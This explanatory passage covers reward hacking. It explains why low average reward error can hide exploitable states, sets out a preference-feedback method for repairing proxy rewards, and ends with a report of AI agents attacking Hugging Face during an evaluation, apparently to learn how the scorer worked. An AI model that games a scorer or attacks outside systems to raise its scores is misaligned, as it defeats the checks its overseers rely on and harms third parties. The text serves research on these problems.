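Designers often learn a reward from recorded behaviour and usually check it by its average error on similar recordings. This check can be almost useless when the task has many steps. Suppose the recorded agent chose between two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps, and one particular sequence leads to a state where the learned reward is 1 but the true reward is 0. Only about one recording in a million ends in that state, so the average error in the final reward is about 0.000001, but an agent trained on the learned reward can reach that state every time.

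A low average error gives some protection if the data cover every state. When each state makes up at least a share m of the data and the average error is ε, the error in any one state is at most ε/m, and the regret per step is at most 2ε/m. But if m is one in a million, guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.02 per step requires an average error of at most one hundred-millionth. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a low enough error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error, regret can still be high under some data distributions.

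One remedy is to collect data where the trained agent actually goes. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a proxy reward that a person has written and learn a correction g:

repaired reward = proxy reward + g.

In each iteration, their method trains a policy on the current reward and pairs its trajectories with those of a reference policy. A person says which trajectory in each pair is better, and the method fits g to all the answers so far. If the trained policy always visits the overrated state, half the trajectories in the new comparisons contain it, instead of one in a million.

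A comparison doesn't determine how to correct the reward. Suppose the proxy gives the boat 12 for circling and 10 for racing, and the person prefers racing. The method could raise racing by more than 2 or lower circling by more than 2. Raising racing might also make other behaviour more attractive if it shares some of the same steps. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore minimise

preference loss + λ₁·L₁ + λ₂·L₂.

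The preference loss measures how badly the repaired reward predicts the person's answers. L₁ penalises any correction to pairs that the proxy already ranked correctly. L₂ penalises corrections to the preferred trajectory in pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly. The lowest-penalty repair is then usually to lower the reward for circling. This suits proxies that assign too much reward, an error that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider typical of reward hacking. They reduce λ₁ and λ₂ over time in case a proxy has other kinds of error.

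Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that, on the reward hacking benchmarks of Pan and colleagues, their method matched or beat all the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed far fewer comparisons. A simulated rater made these comparisons, with preferences that followed the Bradley–Terry model and the true reward. A real person watching a trajectory may not notice that something went wrong. If a hack looks better than honest work, it wins the comparison, which then gives no basis for lowering the hack's reward.

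### Agents on long tasks

The language-model experiments of Farquhar and colleagues had only two steps per episode. An incident outside the laboratory provides some evidence about longer runs. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that the OpenAI agents that attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. Learning about a scorer resembles the robot's set-up step, since it earns no reward by itself but can raise later scores. A single incident can't establish whether the agents behaved this way because training had rewarded similar set-up steps.
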